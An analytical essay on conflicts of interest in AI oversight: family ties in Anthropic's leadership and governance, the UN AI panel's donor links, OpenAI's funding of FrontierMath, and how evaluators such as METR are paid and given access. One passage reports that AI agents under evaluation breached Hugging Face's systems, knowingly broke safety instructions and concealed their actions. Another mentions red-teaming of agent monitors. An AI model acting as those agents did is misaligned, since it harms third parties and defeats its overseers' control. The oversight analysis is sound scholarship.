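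Co-workers were also more likely to leave. In workplaces where such a relationship began, the share of other employees who stayed was 6 percentage points lower than in comparable ones, or about four extra departures in a typical workplace of 71 people. The difference was just over 10 points in smaller workplaces and 2.5 in larger ones. It was 9 points where the subordinate's pay had risen by more than the median and 4 where it had risen by less. Colleagues' resentment of the favouritism could explain that pattern, but tax records don't include people's reasons for leaving.

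The estimates changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft, *Dating and Breaking Up with The Boss* (2024), used data up to 2016 and estimated a 9% gain in earnings and an 8-point fall in employment after a break-up. The current version, *The Impacts of Romantic Relationships with the Boss* (Macdonald, Montonen and Nix, 2025), keeps the 6% gain, the 18% loss and the 6-point fall in retention.

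The study covers only opposite-sex couples who lived together, so it misses brief and secret affairs. A "manager" means any manager in the same workplace, not necessarily the woman's own boss. The results are not specific to AI companies, where people can change jobs more easily than most Finnish workers. The study measures pay, which is not direct evidence of whether a manager would judge a partner's test results more leniently. Research on reviewers who know the applicants they assess is more relevant to that question.

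### Three rules and the incentive to disclose

An employer can ban relationships between managers and the people who report to them, require staff to disclose such relationships, or change who reports to whom so that nobody supervises their partner. Each rule gives a couple different reasons to disclose the relationship or keep it secret.

McDonald's bans relationships in which one partner reports to the other, directly or indirectly, and in 2019 it dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee. A ban may stop some relationships from starting. But a couple already in one face a certain penalty if they confess and only a possible one if they hide it. Unless the company treats confession more leniently than discovery, they have no reason to tell. The people most likely to be biased are then the ones whose relationship nobody knows about. Macdonald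 and colleagues also point out that a ban at Microsoft would have kept Bill and Melinda Gates from dating.

A duty to report punishes the concealment and leaves the relationship alone. Some invented numbers show when it works. Suppose that telling the company costs a couple 2 units in embarrassment and lost privacy, that a couple who hide have a 40% chance of discovery, and that the penalty for hiding is 10. Hiding then has an expected cost of

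0.4 × 10 = 4,

which is more than 2, so the couple should tell. But if one of them is a star researcher with a standing offer from a rival, losing the job might cost only 4. The expected cost of hiding falls to 1.6, and it pays to keep quiet. A duty to report is therefore weakest for the senior people whose ties matter most. An employer can't do much about the rival's offer, but it can lower the cost of telling, for example by letting staff report in confidence to one named person.

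Nix favours rules that stop managers from supervising or evaluating their partners. Changing the reporting line does this, but whoever moves may lose a good project or a promising job. In the example, a move that sets the couple back 1 unit raises their loss from disclosing to 3, and they still disclose. If the move sets them back 3 units, the loss is 5 and they hide the relationship. The junior partner shouldn't have to bear that loss by default. Moving the manager, or guaranteeing the pay of whoever moves, would make disclosure more attractive. Changing the reporting line might also give the junior partner some protection, since an ex who doesn't control her pay can do less damage after a break-up. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that such rules could reduce both favouritism and the losses after a break-up, but tax records don't show which employers had them.

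Changing who an employee reports to may not end the favouritism either. In the Finnish data, the pay gain was only slightly larger in small firms, where the partner was more likely to be the woman's direct boss. Managers can apparently help a partner in other ways, such as by speaking to a colleague who sets her pay.

A ban like McDonald's would not have applied at Thinking Machines, and there was no reporting line to change, because the colleague did not report to Zoph. But Zoph was chief technology officer, a role that normally carries influence well beyond the holder's own team. Only a rule requiring senior leaders to disclose any relationship with another employee would have covered him. He would have had to disclose the relationship before anyone had cause to confront him about it, and the company could then have listed the decisions he should stay out of.

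## Family ties at the head of a laboratory: Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Dario is the chief executive, and Daniela is president and chairs the board. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined the company in January 2025 to work on safety strategy.

The family ties at Anthropic were openly known, whereas Shivon Zilis's colleagues learned of her tie to Elon Musk from a reporter. The Amodeis founded the company together under the same surname, and Karnofsky had mentioned his marriage in public for years. But disclosing these ties doesn't establish whether anyone outside the family can check its members' decisions.

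Much of the evidence comes from the company's stock market listing. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The statement contains the prospectus that an American company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

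### What a listed company must disclose about families

Under Item 401(d) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company must disclose any family relationship among its directors, executive officers and nominees for those posts. The rule covers relationships by blood, marriage or adoption, up to first cousins, whether or not money changes hands. The Amodeis clearly fall under this rule, since both are directors and executives.

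The rule is harder to apply to Karnofsky, who is married to one executive and is the brother-in-law of another. It covers him only if he is a director or an executive officer himself. The SEC counts anyone who makes policy for the company as an executive officer, whatever their job title. An employee who drafts safety proposals normally wouldn't qualify, though one who decided the company's safety policy might.

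The other rule, Item 404(a), covers related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and one of its insiders, an insider's family member, or another company in which they hold an interest. The company must disclose any such deal worth more than $120,000 if the related person has a material interest in it, and must give the person's name, the relationship and the approximate value. Family includes spouses, siblings, in-laws and anyone who shares the insider's home, other than a tenant or an employee. The rule could therefore have covered Karnofsky's housemates in 2017 if OpenAI had been a listed company.

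The rule that matters most for Karnofsky is that employment counts as a deal, so a company has to report any job held by a director's husband that pays more than the threshold, however junior. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has to look back about three years.

Companies must also describe how they review and approve deals of this kind. But neither rule covers the decisions a relative takes part in. An investor can learn from a complete disclosure that the president's husband works at the company and roughly how much he is paid. The company doesn't have to disclose which releases he advised on, who could overrule him, or whether he ever recused himself, though these facts matter more for safety than his pay.

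### What the siblings earn and own

Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025 and Daniela $16.41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the prospectus. Their salaries, share awards and option awards were identical, and the difference came from his higher security costs and his private flights. Each also received $1.15 million for shares the company bought back in June 2025. Investors want to know about such deals because the executive selling the shares also helps run the company buying them.

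The siblings' salaries rose again in 2026, from $700,000 to $1.38 million, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reported. In October the company also promised each of them up to 24 months' salary if they lost their jobs in certain circumstances. It promised Krishna Rao, the finance chief, 12 months.

Each of the seven founders holds between 241 million and 246 million shares, according to figures from the amended prospectus in Financial Express, and Daniela has the fewest. The founders seem to treat one another as equals whether or not they are related. That may explain Daniela's pay better than favoritism by her brother, which an outsider might suspect because presidents usually earn less than chief executives. The committee that oversees executive pay now has an outside chair, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, who joined the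 board in April 2026.

Pay is the smaller interest in any case. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion.

### Karnofsky's job

Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had "quietly hired" Karnofsky the month before. A company spokesperson confirmed that he had joined as a member of the "technical staff". Anthropic had not announced the hire, though Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn page.

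The lack of an announcement is weak evidence of concealment, because companies seldom announce hires at that level. But Karnofsky's experience at Open Philanthropy and on OpenAI's board made him an unusual member of technical staff. That experience is also a good reason to think Anthropic might have wanted to hire him even without the marriage. He has disclosed his financial interest in the company through his wife.

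That interest is now very large. If Karnofsky recommended delaying a release by two months and the news lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, his wife's holding would lose $200 million on paper. The Amodeis have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so perhaps $40 million of the loss would fall on the couple. The pledge reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because people who plan to give money away also have a reason to want more of it.

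Mathews and Goldman describe his job as helping to craft safety strategy. Anthropic's central document on safety strategy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. Because the strictness of these rules can delay or speed up a release, anyone who helps to shape them affects many releases without making the decision on any of them.

Recusal is awkward for Karnofsky because every part of a safety strategy can affect the company's revenue, and so the value of his wife's shares. Keeping an employee out of the decision on one model is easy, but if Karnofsky stepped aside from everything that might move the share price, he would have little left to do. Independent review is more practical. He could write a proposal, and someone with no tie to the family could examine it, with the power to reject it.

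It is hard to find a manager at Anthropic who is independent of Karnofsky's family. In November 2025 the chief technology officer and the chief architect both reported to his wife, Daniela Amodei, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Moving Karnofsky to another team would keep him from working under her, but every reporting line in the company leads up to his brother-in-law, Dario Amodei.

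The same problem affects colleagues who disagree with Karnofsky. An engineer who thinks his proposal is too lax knows that he is married to the president. Even if neither Amodei intervenes, she may decide not to risk her credibility on this argument, and Karnofsky, who might have welcomed the criticism, never hears it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting staff send objections directly to an outside director.

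### The founders' voting company

The seven founders together own roughly an eighth of Anthropic but control most stockholder votes through a company called Founder LLC. It holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how the company votes.

The Amodeis therefore have two of the seven votes and need the support of two of the other five founders to direct the share.

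A simple model shows what voting together is worth. Suppose the siblings always agree, and each of the other five founders is equally likely to vote either way. The siblings lose only if none of the five sides with them, or just one does. Of the 32 ways the five can vote, 6 fit that description, so the siblings get their way with probability

26 ÷ 32 ≈ 81%.

A founder with no ally needs support from at least three of the other six, which happens in 42 of 64 cases, or about 66% of the time. Having a reliable ally therefore raises each sibling's chance of success by about 15 percentage points.

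Real founders don't vote at random. This group left OpenAI together and has stayed together since, so its members probably agree on most things, and then the siblings' votes don't change the outcome. Their votes matter when the other five split three to two against them, because voting together gives their side a four-to-three majority. A dispute over whether to hold back a profitable model could easily divide the founders that way.

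The arrangement still constrains the family more than ordinary founder control would. If Dario alone held the 50.1%, he wouldn't need anyone else's agreement. Reuters contrasts Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among several executives, with SpaceX's listing, which concentrated it in Musk.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the stockholders, elects the other four directors and can remove them. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and describes them in the prospectus as "financially disinterested". The trust's special share carries no economic rights, so the trustees earn nothing from it when the company does well. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express.

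In 2023, before the listing, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders as ceding control of their board to experts whose financial benefit from the company's success would be limited.

"Financially disinterested" refers only to money, so a trustee could be an old friend of the Amodeis or a former employee of Karnofsky and still meet the description. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees in 2023, had worked with both Amodeis at OpenAI and once shared a house with Dario and Karnofsky. He left the trust in 2024, before Karnofsky joined the company. Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded.

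There is no sign that either man was lenient with Anthropic. Shah's link is an ordinary professional one that wouldn't trouble most people. Christiano's was closer, but he was also one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, and excluding him would have left the trust with less knowledge of the subject it was supposed to guard.

That trade-off is hard to avoid. People from national security or public policy are less likely to have personal ties to a founder, but also less likely to notice a weak safety test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be good at spotting an improper deal but poorly equipped to challenge a proposal from Karnofsky on technical grounds. They could make up for that by hiring their own technical advisers, provided the advisers also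 had no ties to the family.

A trustee who has no shares yet but hopes for an executive job at Anthropic also has a financial reason to please its leaders. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would weaken that incentive. Anthropic could also ask trustees to declare any family, household or close friendship tie to a founder or a founder's spouse, and could then publish how it dealt with each one.

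### When the trust and the founders disagree

The trustees have influence through the directors they choose, but they don't approve releases themselves. If safety staff asked for a two-month delay and both Amodeis opposed it, the four directors elected by the trust could still approve the delay because they are a majority of the seven-member board. Founder LLC can't vote them out.

The founders can, however, dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of shareholders with voting rights approves, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over a safety decision of this kind, the founders and employees could ally and neutralise the trustees' control. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

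The requirement that all seven founders agree to dissolve the trust is a strong protection against the family, because any one of the five unrelated founders can block it, as can either sibling. It gives less protection against a motive that all seven share. Each of them has about $20 billion in Anthropic shares, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. In a dispute over a delay that would hurt the share price, nearly all the people whose consent is needed to dissolve the trust would be better off if the model came out on time.

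The Amodeis' relationship doesn't give them a way to remove the trust, because they would need the agreement of people who aren't related to them. The most obvious motive for the group to share would be money. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its protection would be strongest at a time when the present family ties may no longer matter.

### Can relatives check one another?

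There is a reasonable case for letting a family run a safety-minded company. Everyone at Anthropic knows that the chief executive's sister is president, so a director can take that into account when she supports his plan. Zilis's fellow directors couldn't do that. An open tie also can't be credibly denied, so it doesn't raise the doubts about honesty that Zoph's denial did.

Shared aims can also make safety decisions faster. If Dario concluded that a model had to go offline, he wouldn't need to persuade a president who cared mainly about sales. The heads of engineering reported to Daniela in 2025, so she could start at once. Anthropic makes a broader version of this claim in its prospectus, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", Reuters reported. The founders have stayed together for more than five years, which lends the claim some support.

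A sister may be franker with a chief executive than a hired president, who risks her job by telling him he is wrong. Daniela would still be family after a falling-out, and she has as many votes in Founder LLC as her brother and nearly as many shares.

But speed helps only if the decision is right, and the same two people could agree just as quickly to release a model that needed more testing. Frankness is also of limited use if they tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they have talked to each other all their lives and trust each other's judgement.

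Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of serious problems and work independently. They both miss a problem with probability

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that half the time the second reviewer simply adopts the first one's view, and checks properly the other half. When the first has missed a problem, the second now misses it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so both miss it with probability

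0.2 × 0.6 = 12%.

Three times as many problems get through, even though neither has become less competent or less honest. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why two relatives in senior posts can give a company less protection than its organisation chart suggests.

Unrelated founders can defer to each other too. The seven founders worked together at OpenAI, left over disagreements about safety and became rich together. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, may well trust Dario's judgement as much as Daniela does. If so, the family tie adds less to the problem than it appears to, and replacing Daniela with another founder would achieve little. An outsider would be a better check than Daniela or another founder.

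Daniela's position as chair is harder to defend. A board's chair usually shapes its agenda and leads the other directors in judging the chief executive. As Anthropic's president, Daniela would be leading the assessment of her own boss, Dario, which would be a poor arrangement even if they were unrelated. Because they are siblings, it is worse, since the other directors may hesitate to criticise him in front of her.

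The company could fix this without anyone losing a job. An outside director could take the chair, or lead the board whenever it discusses Dario's performance or a safety dispute in which he has taken a side. One candidate is Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, who joined the board in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

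### Whether the ties have changed a decision

Nobody has shown that a family tie changed a safety-relevant decision at Anthropic. One might look for an effect in the company's position on slowing development. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. A family with $40 billion in shares has an obvious reason to prefer that condition.

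A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, and people with no shares in Anthropic also make that argument. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Any chief executive with those bills would find it hard to stop selling new models, whether or not their sister was on the board.

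Better evidence would have to come from inside the company. Karnofsky and colleagues without his ties could each give written advice on the same changes to the safety rules before seeing one another's. Anthropic's outside directors could then compare his advice with theirs over several years. If his were consistently more lenient, the directors would have grounds for concern, though he might simply have different views on risk. If it were consistently stricter, the family could cite that record in its defense, which would be better evidence than its good intentions.

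## Outside assessors with ties to the developers they assess

Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest, even though they don't report to a laboratory's chief executive or depend on the executive's family for a promotion. Many people learn to assess advanced AI by working at a laboratory, and some of the donors who pay for such assessments also invest in AI companies. Readers may not think to look for these conflicts, because they turned to an outsider to avoid them.

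### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

Nominees to the UN panel on AI included Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to humanitarian aid and health. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said all members would serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. So members shouldn't take instructions from their employers. But those who work for a developer still draw a salary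 from it, which gives them a financial interest in what the panel writes about that company and its competitors.

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, on the breach of Hugging Face's systems that summer by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The United Nations' announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

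Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Nobody has shown that these conflicts shaped the brief, and acknowledging them isn't the same as admitting that they did.

### How close is the tie?

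A tie that runs through a donor is weaker than a salary from the developer itself. Some invented numbers give an idea of the difference. Suppose a panel member runs an institute that receives $1 million a year from OpenAI, and there is a 20% chance that OpenAI would stop paying after a harsh report. Writing one then has an expected cost to the institute of

0.2 × $1 million = $200,000.

Now suppose that the money comes from a foundation that owns shares in OpenAI. The foundation would punish a harsh report only if it cared more about its shares than about honest research. If one foundation in ten did, and then reacted as OpenAI would, the expected cost would be

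0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million = $20,000.

The pressure is a tenth as strong, though it might still affect a small institute. A member whose only tie to the foundation is a former colleague there has no money at risk, but might not want to embarrass a friend.

How the donor financed the company also matters. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 as a grant and received no shares. An investor gains when a developer's value rises, so a researcher who depends on that investor has a reason to be gentle with the developer. A researcher who depends on a grant-maker may share its hopes for the project, but a critical report wouldn't cost the grant-maker money.

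It is also unclear which way such ties would push the panel. Many people who fund AI safety research fear that developers are moving too fast, and a member who wanted to please them would write a severe brief like this one. If one of those funders also owned shares in OpenAI, the member would have a reason to write a mild brief too. A funder with shares in a competitor might welcome a severe one. The brief's tone is therefore poor evidence of whether such ties influenced it.

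The nominees have closer ties to developers through their publicly listed jobs than through a shared donor. Tadesse's employer, Microsoft, has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Barral's employer competes with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either nominee swayed the brief, and both know how developers work. But an accurate account of the panel's independence would address these ties before the donors.

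### The panel's rules

The resolution that established the UN's AI panel did not set out how the panel would decide its rules of procedure and working methods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At each of the equivalent UN-backed bodies on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

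When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A national government is an obvious source of pressure on a UN expert, but pressure from a company or donor is less visible because the list of members always gives their nationalities and usually omits their institutes' funders.

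Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden had raised the wider problem two months before the Byline Times article. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Without independence, they wrote, the panel would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups already competing for a place in AI governance. They criticized the lack of explanation, which isn't evidence that a company or donor influenced the report.

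Recusal should be fairly easy for a panel of this size. If every member whose employer invests in OpenAI or competes with it recused themselves from a brief about OpenAI, most of the 40 members would still be available. The UN could list at the front of each brief who had recused themselves and why. Recusal would be harder for ties through donors, which may affect more of the members with expertise in AI safety, but the list could at least record those ties.

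### FrontierMath

A hidden tie can matter more for a test than for an expert report, because readers can argue with a report's reasoning but usually see only a test's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced a test called FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that AI models couldn't learn the answers in training.

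OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath, a set of math problems for testing AI models. Epoch disclosed this on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, conceded in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing its arrangement with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was funding the project, and it hadn't named the laboratory. Some contributors might have refused to help OpenAI, or asked for different terms, if they had known.

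OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to Besiroglu, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But a developer can gain an advantage without training on the answers. For example, its researchers can see which methods score well on a test and use that to choose among versions of a model. Epoch's main safeguard was to keep a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch later explained publicly what OpenAI owned and could access.

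When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have given its own version more computing time, so the result doesn't prove misuse. But it shows why a customer who relies on a developer's score needs to know who ran the test and under what conditions.

Epoch could have avoided most of the criticism by naming OpenAI at the start. A funder who insists on secrecy also prevents the assessor from managing the conflict, because outsiders can't ask for safeguards against a tie they don't know about.

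### Who pays the evaluators

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour must either charge the developers or find money elsewhere. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, relies on donations. METR says it doesn't accept funding from AI companies, or gifts made or directed by employees of the leading ones. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

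METR's rule on gifts is unusually strict, but its summary leaves some gaps. A former employee may still own shares in a laboratory, as may an investor who never worked there. METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine contributions from many donors. METR names the funds, but its list doesn't show whose money is in them. A large donor's shares in a laboratory might be worth asking about, though a small donor's are unlikely to influence a test.

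Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach and asks developers to pay market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that fair payment will help evaluation grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses work where the payment depends on the result. Outside its paid contracts, it takes no grants or investments from the organisations it tests. It also recuses staff with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

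Refusing payment by result removes the crudest incentive, but an evaluator that charges for its work can't easily avoid hoping to be hired again. METR avoids that incentive but still needs things from the laboratories. They give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens" and uses in its research and engineering as well as its tests. Neither organisation can examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

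Access may be a stronger incentive than money for a researcher who cares about AI risk. A non-profit with $71 million in commitments could buy its own tokens, but it could not buy a laboratory's internal records. If METR loses access after a harsh report, it also loses the ability to warn the public about the next model. A researcher could soften the wording of a report for that reason and sincerely believe she was acting for safety.

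### Does METR go easy on the laboratories?

METR's published work gives some evidence that its ties to developers don't stop it from criticizing them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

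METR continued to work with Anthropic after publishing both criticisms, so it evidently didn't lose its access over them. But Anthropic could tolerate these criticisms. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes a METR review that autumn as questioning a risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer who wanted to look tough without delaying anything would write such a review, and so would an honest one who thought the risk was low and the argument poor. A better test would be a model that METR considered too dangerous to release and Anthropic was eager to sell.

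Comparing how an assessor treats different developers could also help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If METR consistently went easier on the company where its staff had the most friends, and other evaluators didn't, that pattern would deserve an explanation. But with four companies and one report, a pattern would be hard to tell from chance.

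### Former colleagues

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and then spent three years at OpenAI. METR's staff also includes former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026).

An assessor who used to work at a laboratory knows where it keeps its records and which questions its managers would rather avoid, but may also have friends there and possibly own shares. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop the tests. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A past job can make an evaluator harsher as well as more lenient, so a rule that considers only friendly feelings would miss bias against a former employer.

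METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. The team had been testing Anthropic's models when Christiano became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that year. There is no evidence that he softened a result, and being a trustee might even have given him a reason to want problems found.

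The work was also less formal than the later reviews. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes it as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and notes that METR had no formal access commitments from the companies. Someone who mistook it for an audit would have worried more than necessary about Christiano's position and also taken too much comfort from the tests.

METR has committed to mitigating conflicts of interest where it can and to disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. These disclosures are more useful to readers than a general list of employees' past jobs, because readers see each conflict alongside the judgement it might have affected, but they can only cover ties that METR knows about.

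Secrecy makes an assessor's conflicts of interest harder to spot. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which cover its funding and its relationships with laboratories as well as technical material. Limiting who knows about a project protects a developer's secrets, but an employee may then not know that a colleague is assessing the company where the colleague's partner works. At least one person at METR therefore needs to see both the list of projects and the list of ties. If that person also has a tie, someone else has to check it.

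Evaluators publish much less about romantic relationships than about money. Apollo mentions only financial interests in its published norms, though it says these norms are only some details of its internal policy. Apart Research, which works on AI safety, has a separate policy on romantic and sexual relationships among its staff. Managers must disclose a relationship with someone in their reporting line within 48 hours of its start, and all employees must disclose any relationship that creates an actual or perceived conflict of interest.

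A 48-hour deadline reveals new relationships sooner than a yearly form would, but it may be too short for two people who don't yet know whether they are in a relationship. The policy is also mainly about the workplace. A rule about reporting lines doesn't help when an evaluator's partner works for the company she is testing, because the couple have different employers.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

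On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish some of the relevant information because it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders such as METR see the evidence and report their conclusions.

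Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

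These terms are better for METR than what the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations. The day before, METR had called for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

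Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

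Requiring the company's approval to publish could mislead readers even if every review is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, seven favourable and three critical, and the company approves all the favourable ones and one of the critical ones. Readers then see eight reviews, 88% of them favourable, although only 70% of the original ten were. The company may have a real reason to block the other two, since critical reviews are more likely to describe a weakness that an attacker could use. It could publish the number of reviews it has blocked without revealing any secrets.

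### Who chooses them, and who can send them away

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable organisation for the work, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or remove them if they cause trouble.

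A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias an assessment even when the evaluator has no tie to the company. Suppose three competent evaluators would estimate a model's chance of causing serious harm at 3%, 5% and 7%, and the true figure is 5%. Their average is right, but a developer that knows their earlier work can pick the one who tends to give low estimates, and the public then hears only 3%. A disclosure form would not reveal the problem, because the evaluator is sincere and has no tie to disclose.

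Anthropic doesn't appear to have done this, since it chose an organisation that had publicly criticised its risk report five months earlier. But a less scrupulous company could, and it could still accurately call its evaluator independent. Having a regulator or an industry body pick from a list of qualified evaluators would prevent this, though the developer might get a less experienced evaluator, as few organisations can do this work.

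METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, so donors presumably pay its evaluators' salaries. This is an advantage over an auditor who bills the company it examines. The published accounts are less clear about who can end METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic entered into it by choice and could presumably decline to renew it, which the evaluators would know without being threatened.

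A fixed term would make an assessor harder to dismiss. Anthropic could, for example, promise METR access for two years and agree to withdraw it only if a third party confirmed a breach of confidentiality. METR could then publish an unwelcome finding in the first month without risking the rest of its access. The pressure would return as the term ran out, but it would be weaker if someone other than Anthropic chose the next assessor.

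### New ties from daily contact

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, and the evaluators need that help. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their capacity just keeping up. His firm has some interest in more security work, but six people are few compared with the staff of a frontier lab.

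Suppose the team can read a quarter of the company's safety documents, and that evidence of a serious problem appears in three of them. If the evaluators choose what to read at random, they miss all three with probability

0.75³ ≈ 42%.

An employee who tells outside evaluators which folder to open can save them almost all the time they would have spent searching. Evaluators therefore do better work if the staff like them, and people tend to like those who are pleasant to them. After a few months of shared lunches, an evaluator may find it hard to write that the person who helped her has been careless. She may also start to see an odd practice as normal because everyone around her does.

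The secrecy rules may make this worse. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic, since METR also tests its competitors. But it means the six evaluators can discuss a doubtful case with Anthropic staff throughout the day but not with most of their colleagues at METR.

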